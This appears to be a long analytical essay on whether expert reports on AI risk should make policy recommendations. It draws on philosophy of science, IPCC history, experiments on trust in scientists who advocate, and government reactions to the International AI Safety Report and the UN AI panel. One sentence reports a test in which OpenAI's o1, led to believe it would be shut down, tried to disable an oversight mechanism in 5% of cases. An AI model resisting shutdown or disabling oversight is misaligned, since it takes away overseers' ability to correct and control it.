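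In simple decision theory, whether to accept a claim depends on its probability and on how much harm each kind of error would do. Suppose that accepting a false claim does harm A, rejecting a true one does harm B, and the claim has probability p. Accepting it has an expected harm of (1 − p) × A, and rejecting it has an expected harm of p × B, so accepting is better when p is greater than A / (A + B). Take the claim that a certain model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The threshold is 10% if wrongly denying the claim would do nine times as much harm as wrongly asserting it, and 90% if the reverse is true. Two scientists who agree that the probability is 30% could therefore write opposite sentences in a report without misreading the evidence, because they weigh the two errors differently.

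The philosopher Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 and extended it to earlier stages of research. Her main example was research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer. Scientists had to choose a significance level, interpret ambiguous data, and decide whether to assume that there is a safe dose. Choices that make dioxins look more dangerous favour strict regulation and its economic costs, while choices that make them look safer risk exposing the public to a carcinogen. Douglas argued that because people act on what scientists tell them, scientists have a moral responsibility to consider the consequences of error.

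AI researchers face similar choices. Bommasani and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o1 model, led to believe that it would be shut down, tried to disable an oversight mechanism in 5% of cases. A summary could describe the same 5% figure as evidence that models resist oversight, as evidence that they usually do not, or as a product of an artificial test.

### Can careful wording avoid the problem?

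Rudner argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% is accepting the hypothesis that it is 30%, and could be wrong about that too. He was anticipating the obvious objection that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide what to accept.

Gregor Betz, a philosopher who defends the ideal of value-free science, gave a better reply in 2013. He argued that scientists can qualify their claims instead of choosing between "dioxins cause cancer" and "dioxins do not cause cancer". They can give a range, present the results of several models, say that something is possible or that nobody has ruled it out, or state what follows if the reader accepts a certain error rate. If a statement is still too uncertain, they can weaken it until it is as secure as the everyday facts that governments rely on, such as that coal burns and plutonium is toxic. In the extreme case, they can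 say that they do not know. Douglas had already objected that someone must still judge whether a statement of uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz accepted that this is sometimes a problem but denied that it always is, because any statement could conceivably be wrong, even that coal burns, and nobody thinks policymakers should worry about that.

Betz is right about many individual sentences. Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing "could not rule out the possibility" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. People with opposite views on regulation could both accept that sentence, and neither would have to decide how dangerous the models are.

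He is less convincing about whole reports. Tests fail to rule out countless possibilities, and the writers were right to mention this one, but they chose it because biological weapons could kill a great many people. The phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" also implies a threshold, and how much doubt is reasonable may depend on what would happen if the claim were false.

Hedging also makes a report less useful. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. That statement is hard to fault, but it gives readers little to plan with. The forecasts and scenarios in the same edition are more informative and more likely to be wrong.

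A moderate position fits these reports better than either extreme. In *Straightening the ‘Value-Laden Turn’*, Stamenkovic (2023) argued that scientists should minimise the influence of outside values when they accept or reject claims, without pretending to exclude it. He thinks opponents of the value-free ideal have not properly answered the original arguments for it, which include preserving public trust and leaving people who use scientific results free to make up their own minds. On this view, neutrality is a matter of degree, and a rule against recommendations and careful hedging both increase it, though neither can make it complete.

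### The IPCC's neutrality rule

Betz's example of good practice was the IPCC. In its guidance, the IPCC tells authors to match their wording to how much they know, from a full probability distribution to an admission that a process is poorly understood. The IPCC also has the best-known rule about advice, describing its work as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive".

The United Nations set up the IPCC in 1988 to prepare a review "and recommendations", including possible elements of a climate convention, according to the mandate that Bommasani quotes. In the first round of work, its members debated response strategies as well as science. Pearce and Mahony (2023) recount that some developing countries feared Western scientists, who dominated the field, might end up dictating the terms of global climate policy. In 1990 governments created a separate committee to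 negotiate the convention, and the IPCC went back to assessing science and promised neutrality. Its rule against recommendations therefore came as much from a dispute over power as from any theory of what science can show. Countries with few AI researchers could have similar reasons to want an international AI report without recommendations.

The IPCC's approval procedure gives governments a further safeguard. Scientists write the long chapters, but government delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line, with the authors present, and approve it by consensus. Governments then find it hard to disown findings they have approved. However, delegates can also bargain over the wording, and they disagree about what counts as neutral.

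*Policy Relevance and Neutrality* (Mahony, 2023) describes how a figure known as "burning embers" caused several of these disagreements. The figure first appeared in the IPCC's third assessment, in 2001, and uses blurred bands of colour to show how risks grow as the planet warms. It was meant to help policymakers decide for themselves what counts as dangerous climate change. A reviewer for the US government thought it came too close to prescribing policy, while other reviewers thought it put the onset of danger too late. When the fourth assessment was in review, an American reviewer found the relevant chapter almost "theological", and a German one wanted it to engage more with the target of limiting warming to 2°C. For the fifth assessment, Britain, with support from Slovenia, proposed removing all the dotted lines from the figure so that it would appear scientifically neutral, although the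 lines did not recommend any action. Mahony concludes that participants repeatedly negotiate the boundary between science and policy because countries have no shared definition of it.

Caution can also mislead readers. The IPCC's fourth assessment left out some extreme projections of sea-level rise because they were too uncertain. Critics said this was a disservice to people who govern coastal cities, because they need to know about unlikely disasters. Leaving out a weak claim favours readers who mainly fear false alarms, even though it looks neutral.

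In *Neutrality, Relevance, Prescription, and the IPCC*, the philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown (2017) examined the IPCC's slogan and concluded that the claim of policy neutrality is extremely misleading, and that misunderstandings of it had damaged the panel's work and image. They looked for a meaning of "neutrality" that the panel could defend and that fits what it does, and did not want it to start issuing instructions. Mahony, drawing on their work, summarises the IPCC's position as refusing to tell governments what to do while telling them that something needs to be done. Saying that something needs to be done is already a value judgment, though a widely shared one.

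Their criticism is more about the promise of neutrality than the practice. An organisation that claims complete neutrality gives its opponents an easy victory, because they will always find a value judgment. The international report's rule against "specific policy recommendations" promises less, and readers can check whether the report follows it.

### Mapping policy pathways

Some members of the IPCC wanted to say much more about policy without telling governments what to choose. The economist Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired its working group on reducing emissions, developed a way to do this with the philosopher Martin Kowarsch. They started from the usual division of labour, in which politicians choose a goal and researchers identify the best means of reaching it. Conditional recommendations depend on this division. In *Cartography of policy paths*, Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) argued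 that it fails because the means have side effects that matter for other goals.

Bioenergy is one of their examples. Suppose governments want to limit warming to 2°C, and economists find that the cheapest way to do so involves vast plantations of energy crops. The plantations would compete with food crops for land and could harm wildlife. The advice "if you want 2°C, grow energy crops" therefore contains an unstated judgment about hunger and biodiversity. A government that learned of these effects might choose another method or a less ambitious goal. It needs to know what the means would do before it can choose a goal sensibly.

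Edenhofer and Kowarsch drew on the American philosopher John Dewey and called their alternative the *pragmatic-enlightened model*. Researchers first analyse the problem thoroughly. With people who have a stake in it, they then work out several *pathways*, each combining goals with ways of reaching them, and trace the practical consequences, including side effects, trade-offs and overlaps between pathways. They should make the value assumptions behind each pathway visible so that readers can compare them. *A policy advice model for the IPCC assessments*, a summary by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, explains that if a pathway turns out to have serious side effects, policymakers should reconsider the goal as well as the means. Edenhofer's working group already followed the model to some extent.

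For the testing of AI models, a small map might contain three pathways:

- **Compulsory outside testing before release.** This suits people who give priority to catching dangers early. It would delay products and could expose trade secrets.
- **Legal protection for independent researchers.** This suits people who want scrutiny without a licensing system. It costs companies less, but researchers would find many dangers only after release.
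- **Publication of developers' own test results.** This suits people who give priority to speed and low costs. It works badly if developers test carelessly or models recognise the tests.

All three pathways work better if companies explain how they test, so a legislator could adopt that measure without first deciding how much delay is acceptable. Another legislator might favour compulsory testing at first, learn that only the largest companies could afford it, and decide that competition matters more. Neither would have learned of these possibilities from a conditional recommendation alone.

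A serious weakness of the model is that people tend to follow the routes on the map. Many of the emissions scenarios in the IPCC's fifth assessment relied on burning plants for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground, a technology that hardly existed at the necessary scale. Critics complained that this made ambitious targets look achievable when governments were doing too little to meet them. The technology later appeared in national plans as a serious option. Mahony reports a concern that the panel had become a "corridor-maker", whose scenarios narrowed the options governments considered and left out more radical ones that did not suit the economic models.

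Mapping would also be harder for AI than for climate policy. Edenhofer and Kowarsch admit that their approach is arduous and faces considerable uncertainty even for climate policy, which draws on decades of research on emissions and energy. Hardly any government has tried the measures above on frontier models for long, so many of the consequences on an AI map would be informed guesses. The map would still be better than a list of risks with no remedies if those guesses were clearly labelled.

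### Advice that goes beyond the evidence

Prescriptive reports are open to the opposite charge, that readers who respect the authors may accept a recommendation without noticing that the argument for it is weak. In *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy*, Brown and Havstad identified a problematic use of scientific authority in climate policy. They argued that an institution such as science has to trade authority against autonomy. The more weight scientists' conclusions carry in public decisions, the weaker the scientists' claim to reach those conclusions without public scrutiny.

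In several passages, the California report gives advice more confidently than its evidence allows. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that disclosure combined with outside verification "effectively creates a 'race to the top'" in safety, because companies with poor practices would attract attention. They cited no study for this. It could happen, but companies could also learn to do well on whatever the verifiers measure. Later they relied on this unsupported claim to argue that companies would face fewer lawsuits and lower costs overall. Their own tobacco example suggests that disclosure could instead lead to more lawsuits, since internal documents about known dangers help people who sue a company.

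They also wrote "we strongly believe" that AI companies are not at the *Pareto frontier*, the point at which nobody can improve one thing without making another worse. That wording at least labels the claim as an opinion. If it is right, companies could disclose much more with little or no harm to privacy, security or innovation. This is plausible, because companies already produce much of the information for their own use and competitors already know some of it. But low transparency scores show only that companies disclose little, not how much harm disclosing more would do.

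The claim about incident reporting is harder to defend. According to Bommasani and colleagues, a system that is mandatory for developers and voluntary for users "maximally grows the evidence base". Their example, an American system for cybersecurity incidents that accepts both kinds of report, shows that such a system can exist, but not that it collects the most evidence. Underreporting in other fields is a reason to doubt that it does. Bommasani and colleagues also suggested that developers who do enough testing before release, and publish a summary, could be exempt from mandatory reporting. That would reduce the evidence and defeat the system's purpose of catching what testing misses. The exemption is even harder to justify given the international finding that tests have become less reliable.

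Even the history of the oil industry supports third-party assessment less than it first appears to. Bommasani and colleagues argued that such assessment could have given policymakers the evidence they needed on climate change, but they also noted that ExxonMobil's internal projections agreed with those of independent academics. Independent evidence was therefore available, so something else, such as lobbying or the cost of giving up fossil fuels, must explain much of the delay in acting.

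These weak passages are all about what a policy would achieve rather than what AI systems can do. This is unsurprising, given how little research there was on regulating frontier AI. A policy-neutral report largely avoids such mistakes by not discussing what policies would achieve, but legislators still have to predict what their laws will do, usually with less help.

Bommasani and colleagues did better on thresholds. Their advice against relying on training compute alone is the most specific in the report and among the best supported. They list the measure's strengths and defects, with references, and add that it may work best as an easily applied first filter. Anyone who disagrees can see which step to dispute.

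## What experiments show about trust in experts who recommend policies

Many scientists avoid recommending policies because they fear that people will stop believing their science. Messling and colleagues (2025), in *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?*, interviewed 47 climate scientists about this concern. Advocacy might reduce the public's trust in scientists, or it might make other scientists doubt the advocates' ability to produce objective knowledge. Experiments have mostly tested the effect on public trust. Typically, people read a short text by a fictional scientist who may or may not recommend a policy, and then rate how credible the scientist seems.

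### Advice compared with information alone

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran an influential experiment of this kind in 2014 and published it in 2017. They recruited a nationally representative sample of 1,235 Americans, who read a biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson and then one Facebook post by him. As Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, describes it, there were six posts, and chance decided which one each person read:

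1. A recent finding, that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million.
2. Information about the risks and effects of climate change.
3. The pros and cons of two policies for reducing emissions.
4. A call for action on climate change that named no particular measure.
5. A call to limit carbon dioxide from power plants.
6. A call to build more nuclear power plants.

Only the call for nuclear power made Wilson less credible, and "only slightly", according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. Most of the advocacy did not significantly affect trust in climate scientists generally. The post on power plants also recommended a specific measure but did not make Wilson less credible, so specificity alone cannot explain the loss. Kotcher and his colleagues pointed out that just over half of Americans opposed new nuclear plants at the time.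 They also thought readers might have suspected Wilson of using climate change as an excuse to promote nuclear energy.

A result of "no significant effect" does not prove that advice is harmless. About 200 people read each post. An experiment of that size will usually detect a fall in credibility of about 0.3 standard deviations, but can easily miss a smaller one. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. By convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.)

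In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) directly tested whether trust in an expert depends on how controversial the recommended policy is. They showed 2,453 American adults a newspaper opinion piece by the same Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version only described the dangers, another added an uncontroversial proposal, and a third added a controversial one. For flu, the uncontroversial proposal was a law requiring hand-washing signs in restaurants and public buildings, and the controversial one was a law requiring every American to get a yearly flu shot.

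Recommending compulsory flu shots lowered Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale, about a quarter of a standard deviation. In three of the other seven comparisons, giving advice raised his credibility by 0.26 to 0.29 points, and in the remaining four it made no clear difference. One of those increases came from a controversial proposal on severe weather. In an earlier test, people had rated compulsory flu shots the most controversial of the four strong proposals, so milder controversy may not reduce credibility. The figures are slightly uncertain because the questionnaire mistakenly offered eight buttons labelled from one to seven.

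A recent Dutch experiment also found a small gain in credibility. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 996 adults who had read about replacing garden tiles with plants. Some read a neutral text, and others read one in which the professor urged everyone to get rid of their tiles. Average credibility was between 5.1 and 5.3 out of seven for every version, and slightly higher when the professor gave advice. The advice may not explain the difference, though, because only the advocacy text mentioned that he had removed the tiles from his own garden. Readers of that text found him more sensitive but no more expert, and they didn't feel more called to change their own gardens.

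A 2020 study by Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland found that people trusted climate scientists less after reading that individual behaviour or public policy had to change, according to the preregistration for *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*. This conflicts with Kotcher's result for a general call to action. It also fits poorly with a review summarised in Scimex's *Distrust in climate scientists comes from a minority*. The review concluded that scientists can call for more climate action and remain trustworthy, but may lose credibility by supporting specific policies, depending on how popular those policies are.

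In the most recent review, *Climate advocacy and activism by scientists*, Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues (2026) concluded that the effects of advocacy depend on who advocates, to whom, how, and in what political setting. They found no consistent evidence that advocacy strengthens or undermines credibility, according to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*. The common belief that any recommendation reduces trust in an expert is therefore too strong, though some recommendations do reduce it.

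### How experts phrase their advice

An expert can recommend a measure without claiming that science requires it. *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat* (Post and Bienzeisler, 2024) reports three experiments in Germany, each with nearly 2,000 adults, that tested whether this distinction affects trust. The experiments concerned closing schools during the Covid-19 pandemic, banning domestic flights because of climate change, and shooting wolves in residential areas. Participants gave their own views and then read a news item quoting a fictional professor, who argued for or against the measure in one of two styles. The *epistocrat* claimed that his research settled what politicians must do. The *honest broker* presented the same research as a good reason for a policy, acknowledged other considerations and left society to weigh them.

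For example, a professor of adolescent psychiatry wanted schools to stay open. As an epistocrat, he said that closures were "no longer justifiable" and that politicians had to listen to the science. As an honest broker, he said that young people's situation would improve only if schools stayed open, but that people were still getting infected and the public should discuss how to balance these concerns.

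The table shows how much more readers trusted the professor as an honest broker. "Opponents" are readers whose views were one standard deviation from the average, on the side opposed to his advice.

| The professor's advice | Gain among all readers (points on a seven-point scale) | Gain among opponents (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep schools open | 0.03, not significant | 0.26 |
| Close schools | 0.15, borderline | No clear gain |
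| Continue domestic flights | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Ban domestic flights | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Shoot wolves in residential areas | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Protect wolves | 0.37 | 0.51 |

In all six cases, opponents also trusted the evidence itself more when the professor spoke as an honest broker. Readers who already agreed with him mostly trusted him equally in both styles. The exception was the advice to keep schools open, where they trusted the honest broker slightly less, by 0.21 standard deviations, perhaps because they wanted him to support their position more firmly.

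Readers' opinions still mattered a great deal. In three of the four cases about flights and wolves, changing the professor's style raised trust about as much as moving a reader's opinion one point closer to his on a seven-point scale. In the fourth, on continuing flights, the change in style had about the same effect as a two-point move. A careful style therefore reduces the gap in trust between supporters and opponents but does not close it.

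These experiments can't show whether experts should give advice at all, because the professor gave some in every version. He also gave less advice as an honest broker. The headline "Open schools" became "Openly discuss opening schools", so readers may have preferred the weaker demand. Post and Bienzeisler checked this in the wolf experiment and found that the style affected trust mostly or entirely through readers' impression that the article invited a public debate. They acknowledge that the epistocrat may also have seemed ruder.

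The experiments also did not measure whether readers came to support the policy. An honest broker could win more trust but persuade fewer people. Post and Bienzeisler cite an international study of Covid-19 vaccines in which openness about drawbacks, such as side effects, increased trust in the authorities but made people less willing to accept the vaccine.

The experiment's honest broker also differs from Pielke's, who sets out several options and leaves the choice to others. The German professor favours one option, so he is partly an advocate, which makes the result more relevant to prescriptive reports. It suggests that such a report can keep more of its opponents' trust if it says which considerations lie outside its evidence. The California report does this when it tells officials to match thresholds to their own goals. It resembles the epistocrat more when it overstates the case for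 its incident reporting system.

Hedging the findings themselves appears to affect trust less. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 experimental studies in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* and found that telling people about uncertainty had no overall effect on their trust in the source. Twenty-three of the studies showed no significant effect either way. The International AI Safety Report's cautious wording therefore probably doesn't reduce readers' trust in it much, but may not increase it much either.

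Koetke (2024) reported experiments in which describing a scientist as intellectually humble made people trust the scientist more, believe the research more and feel more willing to follow recommendations based on it. An expert's reputation seems to improve when they admit they might be wrong, but not when they report a margin of error, although the two sets of studies did not compare these directly.

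### Endorsing a candidate

Policy advice and party politics can have very different effects. Kotcher's participants rated all of Dr Wilson's posts, including the call for nuclear power, as more scientific than political, according to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. The journal *Nature* was much more openly partisan in 2020, when it endorsed Joe Biden for US president.

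In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) surveyed 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021 to study how *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden affected trust in scientific expertise. Half read a summary of the endorsement, which criticised Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic, and the other half read about *Nature*'s new visual design. Zhang compared the answers of the 3,885 people who preferred either Biden or Trump.

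Among Trump supporters, the endorsement reduced trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and trust that it was impartial by 0.63. Biden supporters' views hardly changed. The gap between the two groups over whether *Nature* was well informed became about three and a half times as wide.

The endorsement also affected what people chose to read. Zhang offered participants articles from several sources about how well vaccines worked against new variants. Of the Trump supporters who had read about the design, 37% asked for *Nature*'s article, and the endorsement cut that share by 14 percentage points. Turning down health information during a pandemic is more serious than rating a journal poorly in a survey. There was little evidence that the endorsement changed opinions of Biden or Trump.

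Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, but only by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, and their trust in the organisation that had taken sides fell more.

The losses are far larger than those Beall and colleagues found for compulsory flu shots. But the two experiments used different measures and audiences, and Beall and colleagues averaged over all readers, which can hide a large loss among one group of them. The *Nature* result also doesn't prove that scientists should never recommend a policy, because endorsing a candidate means taking a side on many issues at once, most of them outside any scientist's expertise. Backing a particular bill is probably riskier than recommending a policy and less risky than endorsing a candidate, especially if one party sponsors the bill. The California report neither supported nor opposed any bill, which may therefore have protected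 its authors more than withholding advice would have.

### What people say they want from scientists

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna et al., 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people. In most countries, most people trusted scientists and agreed that they should be more involved in society and policymaking. The average trust score was 3.62 out of five, according to *Informal Education is Essential to Physics* (2025), which summarises the results. People rated scientists highly for competence but only moderately for integrity, benevolence and openness. Recommending a policy probably puts an expert's reputation for those three qualities at more risk than their reputation for competence.

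Involvement in policymaking can include giving evidence without advice. In an earlier survey, from 2021, Viktoria Cologna and colleagues asked more specifically about advocacy. Van Sebille and colleagues report that 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans thought climate scientists should actively advocate specific climate policies. The same research found that advocacy made a hypothetical scientist seem less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy. A rule against recommendations may therefore do more to make a report seem objective than to increase trust in it more broadly.

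Another weakness of general survey questions about advocacy is that respondents may imagine scientists recommending policies they like. Kotcher's participants tolerated most advocacy but objected to advocacy for nuclear power, which a general question would not have revealed.

Trust in scientists also differs by political party, which national averages don't show. *Informal Education is Essential to Physics* cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 76% of Americans trusted scientists to act in the public's best interest, down ten points from before the pandemic. Among Democrats, 88% did, compared with 66% of Republicans. *Explaining Polarized Trust in Scientists* (Altenmüller, Wingen and Schulte, 2024) reports studies with 2,859 participants, which found that people across the political spectrum have stereotypes about scientists' politics, such as that scientists are liberal. These stereotypes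 strongly affect how people's own politics relate to their trust in scientists.

Avoiding policy recommendations removes one reason to distrust an expert, but many people have others. In Kotcher's experiment, conservatives found Dr Wilson less credible than other participants did, whether or not he gave advice. *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA*, a study of 7,800 Americans, tested five strategies for winning conservatives' trust, and PsyPost's *Conservatives less trusting of science compared to liberals in the United States* reports that none worked.

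### When advice costs trust

The best predictor of how people react to an expert's advice is whether they already agree with it. In all six of Post and Bienzeisler's cases, people trusted the professor and his evidence more if he supported their side. Even the uncontroversial subject of garden tiles divided Dutch readers a little. The less concerned they were about climate change, the less credibility the professor gained by giving advice, and the least concerned found him slightly less credible for it. Beall and colleagues cite earlier research in which both liberals and conservatives reacted badly to science that challenged their beliefs.

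People who dislike a remedy can also come to doubt the evidence for the problem, which psychologists call *solution aversion*. Post and Bienzeisler describe a 2014 study by Campbell and Kay, who found that Republicans were more sceptical about climate change when they associated it with government regulation than with free-market policies. Similarly, a legislator who dislikes regulation might doubt the evidence that AI could help someone build a biological weapon if that evidence appears beside a proposal for new rules. Separating findings from advice should reduce this problem, although a suspicious reader can still guess what kind of law a list of dangers is likely to encourage.

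Readers also consider why an expert is giving advice. Beall and colleagues found that advice affected Dr Wilson's credibility partly through what readers thought his motives were, especially whether he wanted to serve the public or persuade it. People have less reason to suspect a hidden motive when a recommendation clearly follows from the expert's own research, which may explain why recommending nuclear power hurt credibility. The evidence for this is indirect, because nuclear power was also less popular than limits on power plants, and readers may just have disliked the idea. The Dutch professor also went outside his field when he recommended financial aid for gardeners, yet readers still rated him highly.

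Expectations may affect trust as much as motives do. In a 2012 study by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, summarised by Beall and colleagues, people who believed that climate scientists aim to inform the public had less trust in a persuasive message, while those who believed that scientists aim to persuade had less trust in a purely informative one. Zhang found a similar pattern among Trump supporters. Those who had thought it very unlikely that *Nature* would endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had done so.

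This means a policy-neutral report could lose more trust than one that offers advice openly, if readers catch its writers recommending something after they promised not to. Bommasani and colleagues faced less of this risk because their readers expected advice.

### From single scientists to AI reports

None of these experiments featured an AI researcher, and the results for other scientists may not carry over. *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* found that how strongly ideology is linked to trust varies by scientific occupation, so the political divide could be wider or narrower for AI researchers than for climate scientists. Beall and colleagues cite research by Critchley showing that the public trusts university scientists more than privately funded ones, whom people consider more interested in personal gain. Companies do much of the research on AI, so an author's employer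 might affect trust more than whether the report gives advice.

Opinions about AI policy may also be easier to change. Post and Bienzeisler found the smallest effects in the dispute over schools, and suggest that a year of heavy media coverage had already settled how much people trusted the experts. Few people outside the field have firm opinions on compute thresholds or adverse event reporting. If Post and Bienzeisler are right, the way experts present such measures could have a larger effect now than after the parties take sides.

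The format is a bigger difference. Participants in these experiments read a Facebook post or a few hundred words from one man and immediately rated him. An AI report has dozens of authors, long chapters and a list of references, and officials may consult it for months. Having many authors could make advice more credible, because readers may assume experts with different views had to agree on it. It could also make the advice look like the programme of an organised group. Eos noted that people might have reacted differently if an institution or professional society had given Dr Wilson's advice. Zhang studied an institution, but it had backed a candidate, which neither AI report did.

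Officials also differ from the general public. They have staff to check claims, they know many of the organisations involved, and they often need advice they can act on. But they have parties and donors to consider, so they may be quicker to notice whose side a recommendation helps.

*Experimentation at the interface of science and policy* offers some evidence about decision-makers, though it covers policy experiments (practical trials of a measure) rather than written reports. The researchers used the same three criteria as Cash and colleagues: credibility, salience and legitimacy. They expected trials designed to advocate a policy to score below 3 for both credibility and legitimacy. Based on 35 responses, these trials instead scored 4.2 for credibility, the same as the average for all the trials, and 3.9 for legitimacy, slightly above the average of 3.8. Their salience score of 3.8 was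 also slightly above the average of 3.6, but the researchers had expected more than 4.

There were so few responses that a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 means little, but advocacy did not get the low scores the researchers predicted. Among the measures of credibility, the advocacy trials scored highest on how reliable respondents thought the organisers were.

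## Who accepted and who rejected the AI reports

The experiments measured how members of the public react to one scientist and a few hundred words. Governments, companies and campaigners have shown what they think of the actual AI reports by nominating experts, voting, refusing and complaining. The reports were meant to win the trust of these groups, but their conduct is harder to interpret than a survey answer, because a government can join a project mainly to please its allies, or leave one whose findings it accepts.

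### Governments behind the International AI Safety Report

The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues lists advisory panel members nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The countries include China, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine, Rwanda and Chile, whose governments take very different approaches to AI.

Nominating an expert commits a government to little. The government can read and comment on the text early, and the disclaimer means it doesn't have to endorse the conclusions. A long list of nominators therefore shows that many governments find the project worth joining, but it is much weaker evidence that they believe the findings. The rule against recommendations helps to keep the commitment small. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. It also quoted Stephen Clare, one of the lead writers, who urged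 policymakers to understand the situation "regardless of where you stand" on policy.

The United States is missing from the list. The 2025 edition named its Department of Commerce, but Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the US government had commented on earlier drafts of the new edition and then declined to back it. The department did not publicly explain why. It may have disliked the content, or it may have refused as part of a general retreat from international agreements, since the United States also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

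A comparison of the two editions favours the second explanation. Bengio chaired both, and neither recommended specific policies. The main difference was that Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as US president days before the first full edition came out. The content also narrowed to risks at the frontier of AI, so an objection to the findings can't be ruled out. An administration that opposes regulation might well dislike an official list of dangers, even one that doesn't recommend policies.

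No other government seems to have followed the United States. Ali, in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, put the number of countries and intergovernmental organisations behind the earlier edition at 33, and the American departure accounts for the drop to 32. American scientists stayed, as did the large American AI companies that review the drafts, but the US government has more power over those companies than any other government does.

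### The vote on the UN Panel

The UN Panel is a second test of whether neutrality protects experts from political rejection. The General Assembly founded it in August 2025, in a resolution described in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. They write an annual report summarising existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and shorter briefs when needed. Their work excludes military uses of AI and is supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing any.

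Governments negotiating the UN Panel disagreed about how independent its experts should be. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His side wanted governments to have a loose supervisory role and more say over nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology companies. The negotiators could not agree on detailed working rules, so they adopted a vague text that left the procedures open. The UN Panel therefore has no equivalent of the IPCC's line-by-line approval by governments.

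More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 seats, according to Euronews (2026), and several UN bodies reviewed them before Secretary-General António Guterres put forward his list. The Assembly could have approved it without a vote, but the United States asked for one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the result on 12 February 2026:

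- 117 countries voted in favour.
- The United States and Paraguay voted against.
- Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.
- The other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote.

According to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China. The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called it "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank.

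The panel had not published anything at that point, so neither objection can have been a reaction to its findings or advice. The American objection was to the UN dealing with AI governance at all, and the Ukrainian one was about a person, so a promise to make no recommendations would not resolve either one. Lovelace described the panel as an attempt to regulate, although it has no power to do so. This suggests that opponents of an institution may pay little attention to the limits of its mandate.

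Neutrality may still have helped to win some of the 117 votes, but there is no way to know how many, because the Assembly never voted on a panel with the power to advise. The United States was hostile to the panel but did not boycott it. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke about AI adoption and economic growth at the July meeting in Geneva where the panel presented its preliminary report.

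### Governments that wanted advice

Many of the governments that supported the panel wanted it to say more. Its co-chairs, Bengio and the Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist Maria Ressa, briefed the Assembly on 19 June 2026. The table shows what some delegations asked for, based on UN Transcripts' automatic transcript, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

| Delegation | Request |
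|---|---|
| Group of 77 and China (the bloc of developing countries) | Asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations" |
| China | Wanted practical recommendations, particularly for developing countries |
| Philippines | Wanted specific recommendations for developing countries |
| India | Wanted the panel to avoid political negotiation and "policy prescription" |
| Switzerland | Said that drafting political recommendations was not the panel's role |
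| Russia | Wanted a politically neutral text, but also asked what steps would keep AI under human oversight |
| European Union and United Kingdom | Asked how the panel would convey that its findings call for action without overstepping its mandate |

India had formally aligned itself with the Group of 77's statement, which asked about recommendations, before arguing against prescription in its own name.

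Bengio replied that the panel makes no recommendations because otherwise it "would be very quickly politicized" and would struggle to stick to the evidence. Weighing the evidence against each country's values was a job for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a separate UN forum for governments. Ressa agreed that policy was the delegates' job, but she also told them that the window to act was open and that the panel was asking them to act. Like the IPCC, the panel urges governments to act without recommending specific policies.

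The requests from developing countries are surprising because some of these countries had feared that Western scientists would dictate policy through the IPCC. The UN Panel's advice may look less foreign to them, since its members come from 33 countries and every region. Some governments may also ask for advice because they badly need help. Uganda's delegate said that developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI systems. If a country has a large AI safety institute, its own staff can turn a summary of research into policy options, while a country without such staff gets less from the same document. Withholding advice may therefore reassure India and Switzerland but deprive the governments that would find it most useful.

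### Too alarming or too timid

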